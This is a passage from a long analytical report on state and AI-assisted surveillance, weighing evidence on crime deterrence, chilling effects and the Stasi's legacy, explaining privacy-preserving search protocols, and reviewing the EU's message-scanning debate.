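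That last finding makes the average hard to interpret, because better lighting or extra guards may account for part of the effect. An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on development, rates confidence in the review by Piza and colleagues as low. The advantage of active monitoring suggests that AI could make cameras more effective, since it can monitor every screen at once, but that advantage may depend on having somebody nearby to respond.

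Denmark provides a stronger test. In 2005 it began to let police register the DNA of anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, such as burglary or simple assault. Before that, they could register only suspects in the most serious cases, and only if the profile was essential to the investigation. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, compares men aged 18 to 30 charged before the reform with those charged afterwards. The share of these men in the database rose from 4 per cent in May 2005 to almost 40 per cent in October. The study leaves out the months in between, when summer holidays and a delay in stocking sampling kits slowed the change. Hardly anyone times an arrest around a change in database rules, so the two groups should have differed mainly in how many of them police registered.

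Registration cut the share of men convicted of another crime committed within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent. The effect lasted at least three years. The sample covered 38,674 men and 66,911 charges, and the researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years.

A DNA database lowers crime figures by deterring some crimes and raises them by helping police solve others that would have stayed unsolved. Anker and her co-authors separated the two effects by looking at charges brought within three weeks of a crime. A DNA result can take about four weeks, so the database can hardly have led police to these suspects, and a fall in such quick charges must come from deterrence. The team estimated that registration made police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify an offender, and that a 1 per cent rise in the probability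 of detection reduced crime by 2.7 per cent. For example, if police went from solving 30 crimes in every hundred to solving 33, a 10 per cent increase, crime would fall by about 27 per cent.

The reduction in crime was statistically significant in every group except the older offenders, who in this sample were aged 24 to 30. Younger men were also more likely to enrol in education, older men to have a job, and first-time offenders to marry. Surveillance can evidently help the person under it if it keeps him from a crime that would have sent him to prison.

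The Danish results are good evidence for keeping track of people whom the police already have reason to suspect, but they give no estimate of how much crime a state would prevent by registering or filming everybody else. About 15 per cent of the men charged before the reform were convicted again within a year, a rate 150,000 times the one in a million that Bostrom considers plausible for would-be mass murderers. A DNA profile also reveals little about daily life unless it matches a sample from a crime scene. Doleac argues in Brookings' *DNA databases deter crime without filling prisons* that it intrudes on privacy much less than cameras or GPS monitoring.

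### The Croydon cameras

The evidence that live facial recognition deters crime is much weaker. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used cameras fixed to lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls were 21 per cent lower. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, which made one false alert.

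The cameras ran only when officers were on the street. At a rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests imply about 100 hours of operation, or little more than 2 per cent of the six months. If the cameras caused the whole fall in crime, most of the effect must have come while they were switched off. That is possible, because thieves may not have known when the cameras were running. The arrests may also have taken active offenders off the street, since 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon. The figures do not distinguish the effect of removing thieves from the effect of deterring them.

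The comparison with the previous year has other weaknesses. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. When a place has unusually high crime one year, the cause is often partly chance, and crime there tends to be closer to average the next year whatever the police do. Crime may also have been falling across London, where police were reporting record-low murder rates in January, according to Biometric Update. Specialist officers and neighbourhood patrols attended every operation, and patrols can deter crime without cameras. The Met had also used facial recognition in Croydon before the pilot, so the pilot was not being compared with a period without the technology.

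Halfway through the pilot, HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* reported a 12 per cent fall in crime. The figure for the full six months was 10.5 per cent, so if both halves had similar amounts of crime the year before, the fall in the second half was only about 9 per cent.

The police could get a much better answer by listing similar high streets, drawing lots to decide which get cameras first, and comparing crime across all of them. The government has promised to fund 40 more camera vans, and since they cannot be everywhere at once, a lottery would cost almost nothing. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, which is about London's West End, the Metropolitan Police instead writes of Croydon that "the results speak for themselves".

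### Thieves who move and killers who don't care

A real fall in crime on one street may not make the city safer, because a thief who avoids the cameras can walk round the corner, wait until the officers leave or take up online fraud. To detect this displacement, researchers also have to count crime in the surrounding streets and other types of crime. Sometimes they find that crime has fallen nearby too, perhaps because offenders do not know how far the cameras' coverage extends.

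The objection that surveillance moves crime elsewhere is stronger against watching a few streets than against watching everywhere, because complete coverage leaves criminals nowhere unwatched to go. But they can still change their methods. If phones are monitored and kitchens are not, people will plan crimes in kitchens, which is why Bostrom's imaginary panopticon requires everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

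Some offenders do not respond to the chance of capture. A man in a drunken rage does not consider it. Punishment is almost no threat to somebody who intends to die during an attack, as the Tumbler Ridge killer apparently did, so raising the chance of capture from 10 to 90 per cent makes almost no difference. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" includes people like this. Surveillance can stop them only by finding them in time, so its success in deterring car thieves does not show how well it would work against them.

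### Seven years of everybody's phone records

The US government tried to find terrorists in the phone records of almost the entire country. Beginning in late 2001, the NSA collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain phone companies. The records showed the two numbers, the date and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. An analyst could start with a number that an authorised official reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would take in about a million phones.

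After the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, examined it with access to classified briefings. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the board chairman's testimony to Congress, reports that the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

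The programme did supply extra leads about known suspects, though these largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and it helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection. The board recommended ending the programme and, until then, limiting analysts to two steps from the first number, which on the same assumption would cover about 10,000 phones. Two of the board's five members disagreed with two of the 12 recommendations and with some of the analysis.

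A defender of the programme could reply that large attacks are rare and that preventing one might justify the expense. Seven years without a decisive success is too short a record to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that such a programme would succeed once every two or three years. But the same reply would protect any programme with no successes from criticism for years. A better reply is that analysts at the time could not interpret records as AI now can, so the board's finding does not set a limit on what a future system might achieve.

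Official assessments since then have covered particular programmes. Later in 2014 the board took a more favourable view of a separate programme that targeted foreigners abroad. Congress ended the indiscriminate collection of phone records in 2015. In 2020 the board reported that a narrower replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, write that the national security agencies have never provided a full analysis of the costs and benefits of mass surveillance, or shown that it stopped attacks they could not have prevented by other means. Both oppose mass surveillance, but the agencies hold the data and are responsible for producing such an analysis.

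Few people outside the government knew about the phone records programme before June 2013, so it could do little to deter terrorists or frighten anybody else. Snowden's disclosures changed what the public believed about surveillance, while the surveillance stayed much the same. This gave researchers an unusual chance to measure how the belief affected people's behaviour.

### Reading less about terrorism

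The legal scholar Jon Penney used the disclosures to look for a chilling effect on Wikipedia. He took 48 articles matching the terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted how often people opened them each month from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the sudden change between them.

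| Articles | Sudden drop in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% |
| The same without the article on Hamas | 24% |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney removed the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Monthly views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. When he included the Hamas article, he found no significant change in the long-term trend, so the evidence that the effect lasted depends on leaving out that one article.

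The drop in June does not depend on that choice, but its size is uncertain. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent that month, which leaves only about 9 of the 24 percentage points to explain. The articles on domestic security offer another comparison, because they should have attracted similar readers without worrying them. Views of the most sensitive articles fell by 7 points more than views of those articles in one version of the analysis, and by 18 points more (25 per cent against 7) in a version that allows for the similarity of neighbouring months.

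The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could explain some of the difference, since part of the drop in June may have been a return to normal after weeks of unusual interest in terrorism. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew that the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is slightly on the unlikely side, which fits a modest chilling effect better than a dramatic one.

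An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent after the disclosures. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to normal after a few months. Together, the two studies make it likely that the news deterred some people from lawful reading, but they do not establish how many people or for how long.

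The expected-cost rule suggests that the chill should also depend on the punishment people fear and on how much the authorities tolerate. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each person weighs the wish to speak against the risk of punishment. Under perfect surveillance, people who are bold enough speak out fully and everyone else stays within what the authorities allow, regardless of how much they want to say. The Snowden disclosures changed only the perceived level of surveillance. In Hong Kong, by contrast, a new national security law reduced tolerance and increased penalties, and Twitter users responded by deleting old posts, restricting their accounts and avoiding politics. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, since most theories of self-censorship would predict the same reactions.

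A newer experiment by Festic, Buchi and colleagues used a representative sample to study "dataveillance", the automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces. As a person's exposure to it increased, they felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things online. But people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less, perhaps because some of them got used to it. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the Wikipedia figures, but it mainly measured how people said they felt, and someone who feels uneasy may still look up an article.

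### What the Stasi's informers left behind

The harm could also build up over decades, too slowly for a short experiment to detect. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studied how East Germans fared after reunification, depending on how many Stasi informers had worked in their home county. The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor, so the study compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office decided how densely to recruit informers, while the central government in East Berlin decided almost everything else.

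An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, a little over a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 of a standard deviation and the chance of intending to vote by 4.5 percentage points. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros, about the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Religion, voting and unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s did not differ systematically between the more and less heavily watched sides of the borders, so the differences probably arose later.

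The study is good evidence that a denser network of informers did lasting damage, but how it did so is less clear. Places with more informers may also have had more arrests and ruined careers, so some of the damage could have come from how the Stasi used its information, not just from the watching. Since 1992 people have been able to read their own files, and some learned that a friend or colleague had informed on them. Cameras don't involve that kind of betrayal, so AI surveillance might do less harm to trust between neighbours, while doing as much or more harm to trust in the state. Everyone in the study had also lived under the same dictatorship, so it cannot show what similar monitoring would do in a country with free courts and newspapers.

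### What it means to leave most people unaffected

Some supporters of AI surveillance hope it could stop a few dangerous people while leaving most people unaffected. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as being affected.

The Croydon cameras' software compared the faces of 470,000 passers-by with a watchlist. The cameras affected all of these people if a search counts, but very few if only an encounter with the police does. The software deleted the images of people who did not match, and many people may regard a check that leaves no record as trivial. The NSA, however, kept its phone records for five years. If it became interested in someone in the fifth year, it could use those records to find out whom that person had called and when, even if collecting them had seemed harmless at the time.

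People may also give up lawful activities without ever coming to a watcher's attention. If knowing they were watched led one innocent person in a thousand to drop some lawful activity, that would affect about 330,000 people in a country of 330 million, as many as the very accurate system in the earlier illustration wrongly flagged. Nobody would count them, because a decision not to read an article or phone a journalist leaves no record. Medine told Congress that bulk collection could be expected to make sources warier of journalists and to hinder advocacy groups from communicating confidentially with donors and whistleblowers. Even if few people fall silent, everyone who relies on what they would have revealed loses something.

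Surveillance can also put people at the mercy of whoever controls it, even if the controller does nothing. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could do so at any time. On this view, a government that can open anyone's file at will makes everyone less free, including people who have never heard of the system and behave as they did before.

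The oversight board saw no evidence that officials were deliberately misusing the phone records, but it similarly concluded that collecting them for a whole nation "fundamentally shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens". It warned that officials could use the records to harass, blackmail or intimidate people, as American officials had done with personal information in the twentieth century.

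Critics of Pettit's definition say that a power takes away freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it. They argue that every state with an army could crush its citizens, yet most people in well-run countries do not feel enslaved. Pettit answers that power is not arbitrary if the people subject to it can control how officials use it, for example through courts and elections. Both sides can therefore agree that the same cameras threaten freedom more where an official can search them on a whim than where a judge must approve each search. They disagree about whether a long record of good behaviour by officials is enough by itself to secure freedom. Pettit would say it is not, because the record depends on officials continuing to choose well.

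The claim that innocent people are "unaffected" by surveillance is close to true for arrests and wrongful stops when a system is as precise as the Met's. But innocent people are still searched, and it is doubtful that their lawful reading and speech are unaffected, since the evidence indicates some chilling effect without showing how large it is.

### Perfect enforcement and laws that people had to break

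Deterring the guilty is plainly good only if the law is good. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, AI systems will soon be able to notice littering and jaywalking as readily as shoplifting, and to fine people on the spot. The essay describes Lao Duan, whom Chinese authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a major junction recognised him, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy.

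Legislators set many penalties on the assumption that most offenders would escape. If a city fines people $500 for dropping litter and catches one in a hundred, the expected cost of dropping it is $5. If cameras catch everybody, the expected cost rises to $500, although nobody has voted for a harsher law. Cutting the fine to $5 would restore the old level of deterrence, but a government that relied on the revenue would have little reason to do so.

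The essay's larger concern is moral change, because perfect enforcement would prevent the experience that might discredit a bad law. Its examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use, which were first illegal and widely thought immoral, then illegal but widely accepted, and only then legal. In the middle stage, people had to break the law, mostly undetected, for others to see that little harm followed. If the police had caught every gay couple in 1950, far fewer couples would have lived openly enough to change anybody's mind.

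Undetected lawbreaking can help people change laws openly, because open reform works best when people can already see the alternative. They can campaign, publish research, vote, or point to a neighbouring country that has already made the change, but the first country to reform has no neighbour to copy. When several American states legalised marijuana by popular vote, millions of voters had already tried the drug or knew somebody who had, and much of what they knew about it came from illegal use. Nobody has measured how much undetected lawbreaking such changes require. Enforcement that catches half of all offenders might still leave enough, so this is a much stronger argument against perfect enforcement than against better enforcement.

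Crime also takes freedom from its victims. A woman who avoids the high street after dark because men have attacked other women there has given up a lawful activity out of fear, just as the nervous Wikipedia reader has. Secrecy has protected violent husbands as well as gay couples, and some moral progress has consisted of punishing what people used to tolerate, such as drunk driving and violence within marriage. A wife whose husband could beat her without consequence is also unfree by Pettit's definition, even on days when he doesn't. Better detection could free her from his power, provided the police act on what they learn.

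Governments could answer much of the objection by automating enforcement only for crimes that have a victim, which would leave private marijuana use and consensual activity between adults alone. This limit would depend on policy, because software that recognises assaults can also be trained to recognise marijuana use.

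## Designs that search for a few and shield the rest

Phone-record databases and chatbot monitoring expose the private lives of many people to officials or employees who have no interest in most of them. Some computer scientists consider this a design flaw and think better engineering could remove much of the exposure. They have devised searches that reveal the few people who meet a stated criterion and hide as much as possible of everyone else's records.

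### The dog and the bag

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the general case for such designs in a 2018 talk. A police officer without special tools who wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb can either open it and see everything inside or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer can open the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never errs, the owner of a harmless bag reveals only that it holds no bomb.

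The dog also makes the search easier to check. The bag's owner can see that the dog sniffed it and that nobody rummaged through it, and can hear whether the dog barked. Governments often object that this kind of openness would teach people how to evade the search. Garfinkel accepts that security conflicts to some extent with both privacy and openness, but argues that technology can reduce both conflicts. Early airport body scanners, for example, showed American security staff a detailed image of each passenger's naked body, while later software marks suspicious spots on a generic outline.

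Garfinkel expects automation to make such designs more common. Software can examine data first, so that a person sees only what it flags. It can also blur the faces of bystanders in police video and log every search. It is unlikely to repeat the abuse by NSA staff who looked up former girlfriends, which was common enough to have a name, "LoveInt". An auditor can test one program that police use in thousands of cases far more easily than thousands of officers who each use their own judgement. London's police can publish the share of their facial recognition alerts that are false, but nobody knows how often a particular officer's "reasonable suspicion" turns out to be right.

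Automation also removes some of the safeguards that come with using a sniffer dog. A dog takes months to train and detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas a program can start looking for something else after an overnight update. The people it searches also cannot tell when it has flagged them. Logs are useful only if somebody independent reads them. Error rates are easy to measure for recognizing faces but not for detecting murderous intentions, and when bombs are very rare, most of the bags that even a good detector flags will be harmless.

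### One phone near three banks

The FBI once tried to identify bank robbers by collecting records from mobile phone towers near three banks at the times of the robberies. Of about 150,000 phones, only one had been near all three, and it belonged to one of the robbers. The FBI had also obtained the numbers of about 150,000 bystanders. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) point out in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* that no established procedure prevented it from keeping those numbers, sharing them or investigating their owners.

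In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), the same three computer scientists had already shown how to run this search without exposing bystanders. Their method is a form of private set intersection, which finds the entries that several lists share without revealing the rest. Several government agencies must take part, so that none can read the records alone.

1. A repository holds the tower records under layers of encryption, one for each agency. This encryption has a random ingredient, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears, and nobody can yet tell which records match.
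2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer from every record and adds a new one with a temporary key. The new kind of layer has no random ingredient. The other agencies' layers prevent it from reading anything as it does so.
3. When every agency has finished, a given phone number looks the same wherever it appears. The agencies compare the scrambled lists and count the entries that appear in all of them.
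4. If there are only a few, the agencies unscramble those entries and no others. If there are far more than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the result.

This works because the agencies can add and remove their layers in any order. To add the second kind of layer, an agency raises the number to a secret power, divides by a large prime and keeps the remainder. Suppose the phone number is 2, the prime is 23, and two agencies chose the powers 3 and 5. The first agency turns 2 into 8, and the second turns 8 into 16, the remainder when 8⁵ is divided by 23. If the second agency goes first, it turns 2 into 9, and the first then turns 9 into 16 as well. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work backwards without the keys.

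The 2014 version took 116 minutes to process 150,000 records. By 2016 Segal and colleagues had cut this to 10.5 minutes, using three servers running eight threads (parallel streams of calculation) each. At five cents per thread-hour, that would cost about 20 cents. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, the same servers could process 330 million in 16 days. An ordinary computer can compare unencrypted lists of 150,000 numbers in under a second. Protecting privacy therefore makes the computing at least hundreds of times more expensive, but the total cost is still trivial compared with a detective's wages.

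Segal and colleagues extended the method to contact chaining, in which NSA analysts traced calls outwards from a suspect's phone. If each phone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 phones, and one call to a popular pizza restaurant puts all its other recent customers two steps from the suspect. In their design, the phone companies supply the 27,000 numbers in encrypted form, which took under two minutes in tests. The agencies then decrypt only the numbers that also appear on another list, such as phones near a crime scene. The NSA, by contrast, held everyone's records in readable form and relied on rules about who could look at them.

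They also propose a legal principle that any procedure for handling private information about people who are not suspects must be public and unclassified. The police could still keep the details of a particular investigation secret. The NSA's programme would have violated this principle for as long as it stayed secret.

Private set intersection suits crimes that leave a precise and unusual trace. If the three banks had been in one city with a million phones, and each tower had recorded a random 50,000 of them, about 125 phones would have been near all three by chance. The method also misses a robber who leaves the phone at home. It works just as well for finding people who attended three protests. That search would probably return hundreds of numbers, and an agency that noticed could delete its key. But this safeguard requires at least one agency willing to obstruct the others, which depends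 on politics and can't be ensured by cryptography.

The FBI used its ordinary method in the robbers' case, and the private version is still a research prototype, as far as is publicly known. Related techniques have had some use in Estonia. Researchers there linked education and tax records to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate, without anyone seeing the combined data. Garfinkel describes a similar protocol from 2015 that detects tax fraud by finding purchases that one company reports but the supposed seller does not. He believed the Estonian government had used it, but he was not certain.

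### Adding noise to a search for terrorists

The results of a search can also expose innocent people. Suppose Alice, a journalist, is the only link between two terrorist cells. If police arrest one cell and then go straight to the other, somebody who knows her may work out whom she has been talking to, even if the police never mention her.

Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, designed a way to search a social network for targets while protecting the privacy of everyone else. Targets are people such as terrorists or those infected with a dangerous disease, and the rest of the population is protected. The private information is who has contact with whom. An agency can learn whether someone is a target only by investigating them. Investigations are expensive, so it has to choose carefully whom to investigate.

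Their guarantee adapts differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. The ordinary standard protects everybody equally, so it would also prevent a search from reliably naming terrorists. The adapted version withdraws the protection from targets. Let G be the real network and G′ the same network with one protected person's contacts changed in any way at all. A search A meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

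Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

The closer the factor e^ε, or "risk multiplier", is to 1, the better the protection. Suppose that if all Alice's contacts were innocuous, the published results would give her a 10 per cent risk of losing her job. With a risk multiplier of 1.17, her real contacts could raise that risk to at most 11.7 per cent.

The search starts from one known target. It scores that person's contacts by how closely they are connected to the targets found so far, for example by the number of acquaintances they share, and investigates the highest-scoring contacts first. Whenever it finds another target, it adds that person's contacts to the queue. This stage needs no noise, because the search will eventually find every target in the cell regardless of who the protected people's contacts are.

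When the queue is empty, the search has to jump to another cell, and protected people like Alice may provide the only clues. It therefore scores everyone it has not investigated, adds a random number to each score, and investigates people in the resulting order until it finds a target. The random numbers come from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has scale Δ/ε. Here Δ is the most that one protected person's contacts can change a target's score. In the experiments Δ was 1 and ε was 1/20, so the noise moved a score by 20 points on average, and someone with five shared acquaintances could easily rank ahead of someone with 25.

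Each jump weakens the privacy guarantee. Kearns and colleagues proved that a search finding k separate cells satisfies the standard with (k − 1) × ε in place of ε. With their settings, the risk multiplier is 1.16 after four cells and 1.92 after 14.

They tested the search on two real networks, one of 235,710 film actors linked by appearing in the same films and one of 956,043 scientists linked by writing papers together. Neither contained any terrorists, so they chose targets using a random process that spread along the links. They ran the private search 200 times in each of several set-ups and compared it with the same search without noise. In the film network, when most targets belonged to one large cell, the private search found almost as many as the search without noise, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17. The gap was larger when the targets formed several medium-sized cells. When all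 the cells were small, both searches found few targets, and the private one found only slightly fewer than the other. The risk multiplier stayed below 2 throughout, and the results for the scientists were similar.

The guarantee protects Alice only from people who see the list of confirmed targets. The agency has the whole contact network and may investigate her. Kearns and colleagues call such investigations an "intrusion" that their method does not prevent. The noise can cause more of them, because it sends investigators to people with lower scores. They observe that an agency could satisfy the standard perfectly, with ε equal to zero, by investigating everyone and naming only the targets. A state that secretly read everyone's letters and published an accurate list of terrorists would meet this standard, though most people would not call that privacy.

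Lone attackers are a further difficulty, because each one is a separate cell. If the 330 plotters in the earlier example of a large country had no contact with one another, finding them all with the same amount of noise would allow a risk multiplier of about 14 million, which is no protection at all. Their contacts would also provide few leads. The method is therefore much better suited to organised groups and epidemics than to the solitary mass murderers who worry Bostrom.

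Lawfare's *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm* concludes that innocent people still lose some privacy and the search loses some effectiveness, but that a government can now choose explicitly how much of each to give up. This improves on arguing about privacy and security in the abstract, provided the government states the values it has chosen.

### When the evidence is the private data

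The model assumes that whether someone is a target is a fixed fact, separate from their private data, and that an investigation can establish it without error. This fits an infection, which a blood test can detect without anyone reading the patient's messages, but it fits a murder plot poorly. A plotter is defined by intention, and the evidence of intention is mostly in messages, searches and purchases, the same data that innocent people want to keep private.

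Kearns and colleagues leave open whether a rigorous guarantee is possible in such a case. Their definition compares two networks in which the same people are targets. If a change in Alice's data could turn her from a protected person into a target, the comparison no longer applies. Her absence from the list would also reveal that her messages did not meet the criterion.

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by running an AI model on everyone's messages while they stay encrypted and decrypting only those it flags. This is possible in principle because secure multiparty computation, a family of techniques that includes private set intersection, can perform any calculation on data that none of the participants can read. But it is still far too slow for a large language model to process a whole country's messages.

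Even a fast version would protect innocent people only if the model did not flag them. In the earlier example, a very accurate system flagged 330,000 innocent people along with 327 plotters. Encryption would keep the other 329.7 million people's messages hidden, which is an important benefit, but investigators would still read the messages of the 330,000. Protecting them too would require the model to make fewer mistakes, and cryptography cannot help with that. It might even make mistakes harder to find, since auditors could not simply read a sample of unflagged messages to see what the model missed.

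### Proving that an agency followed its rule

Police sometimes want to keep their search criterion secret. Suppose customs officers use a points system to choose which travellers to search. Publishing it would teach smugglers how to score low, but if it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officers follow it or stop people they dislike. Garfinkel describes 2016 work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who showed that an agency can often prove it is applying an approved rule without revealing the rule.

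The technique relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour without telling him which is red and which is green. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

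Customs could use such proofs roughly like this. A court or a parliamentary committee reads the points system in private and approves it. Customs then publishes a commitment, a string of characters calculated from the system's text and a random number. Nobody can work out the system from the string, and customs cannot later find a different system that fits it. For each traveller it scores, customs publishes a similar commitment to the traveller's data, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the approved system gives the score officers acted on. Anyone can check the proof with public software, and an officer who stopped a traveller on a whim would have no valid proof to show.

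The proof can also show some properties of the rule, such as that it gives the same score to two travellers who differ only in religion. But a rule that ignores religion can still penalise a neighbourhood where most people share one. The proof would still be valid in that case, or if an officer had entered false data, or if the committee had approved a bad rule. It also does not cover a second, unofficial system for which the agency publishes no proofs.

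A proof that the software ran correctly would not have prevented most of the wrongful arrests that followed face matches. The software may well have worked as its makers intended, but detectives did not look for other evidence. A proof would have helped if it covered the whole procedure, so that a judge could refuse any warrant application without a valid record that somebody had checked the suspect's alibi, although that record would show only that an officer had marked the check as done.

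Generating a proof takes far more computing than making the decision. The difference hardly matters for a points system with 20 questions, but a large neural network performs billions of multiplications for each word it processes, and the proof has to account for all of them. Proofs therefore take the most computing for the systems that raise the most concern about hidden errors.

### Scanning on the phone itself

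Client-side scanning bypasses end-to-end encryption by checking messages on the user's phone before the phone encrypts them. To find known images of child abuse, software converts each picture into a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. The software then compares this code with a list of codes for known images and reports only the matches.

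In principle, checking pictures on a phone against a list works like Garfinkel's dog, because pictures that do not match stay private and nobody has to weaken the encryption. In 2021 Apple announced a version that used private set intersection, so that the phone could not read the list and the company would learn only about matches. Apple abandoned the plan the following year after strong criticism.

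Some of that criticism came in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a paper by 14 cryptographers and security researchers. As *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises it, the 2021 paper argued that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. It also warned that governments could make the scanner search for other content. The software only compares codes, so it works the same way whether a code stands for an abuse image, a protest poster or a cartoon of the president. The phone's owner cannot check which pictures are on the list, because the codes do not show them and publishing them would be a crime.

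Cryptography can make secret additions harder. A company could require child protection organisations in several countries to approve every code, and prove that the list on each phone is the one they approved. This would seriously hinder an official trying to secretly add a protest poster, but it would not stop a parliament from openly extending the list by law. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford present their protocols as useful only in combination with sound policy and the rule of law. Scanning depends on both even more, because the scanner is already installed on everybody's phone when the law changes.

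### The European Union's message-scanning law

The European Union has been arguing for more than four years about how far such scanning should go. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call "Chat Control", that would let authorities order a messaging service to scan for child abuse material and grooming (attempts by adults to gain a child's trust for sexual purposes). According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the orders could have covered encrypted services and lasted up to 24 months for abuse material and 12 for grooming. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, dropped compulsory scanning and proposed a permanent version of the temporary permission for voluntary scanning.

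That permission lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament had refused by a single vote to extend it. In July a majority of those voting opposed it again, but rejecting it at that stage required 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*. The permission therefore returned until 3 April 2028, but it now expressly excludes any content that a service has encrypted end to end or is going to encrypt, which rules out client-side scanning. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

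In the talks on a permanent law, the Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific suspects, known images and cases a judge has approved. At least nine governments want services to be allowed to scan everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. In this report's terms, the Parliament favours targeted surveillance, while these governments favour mass surveillance that is supposed to disturb only the guilty.

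The case for scanning everyone is that a judge can approve a search only of someone the police already suspect, and many abusers would not come under suspicion without scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. It considers matching known images effective and protective of privacy.

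More than 600 scientists from 34 countries disagreed in an open letter in early December 2026. TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning* reports that they cited studies showing that common perceptual hashes are easy to evade and can lead to false accusations. They also said that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with error rates "below a few percent", and that errors at that rate would produce millions of false flags a day on a large messaging service. The foundation's chief technology officer has previously dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

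The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Whether a picture matches a known image is a fairly precise question, like whether a phone was near three banks. Whether an adult is grooming a child depends on the adult's intent, and a kind message from a football coach may read much like an abuser's first message. The permission in force since July reflects this difference. According to Kosmo, it requires a person to confirm a flag for a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, but does not expressly require this for known images.

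The scientists also compare client-side scanning to a camera in every living room that sends footage of domestic disputes to the police. The comparison exaggerates what matching known images does, since the phone sends nothing unless it finds a match. It more fairly describes scanning for grooming, where software has to interpret whole conversations and people have to read the ones it flags.

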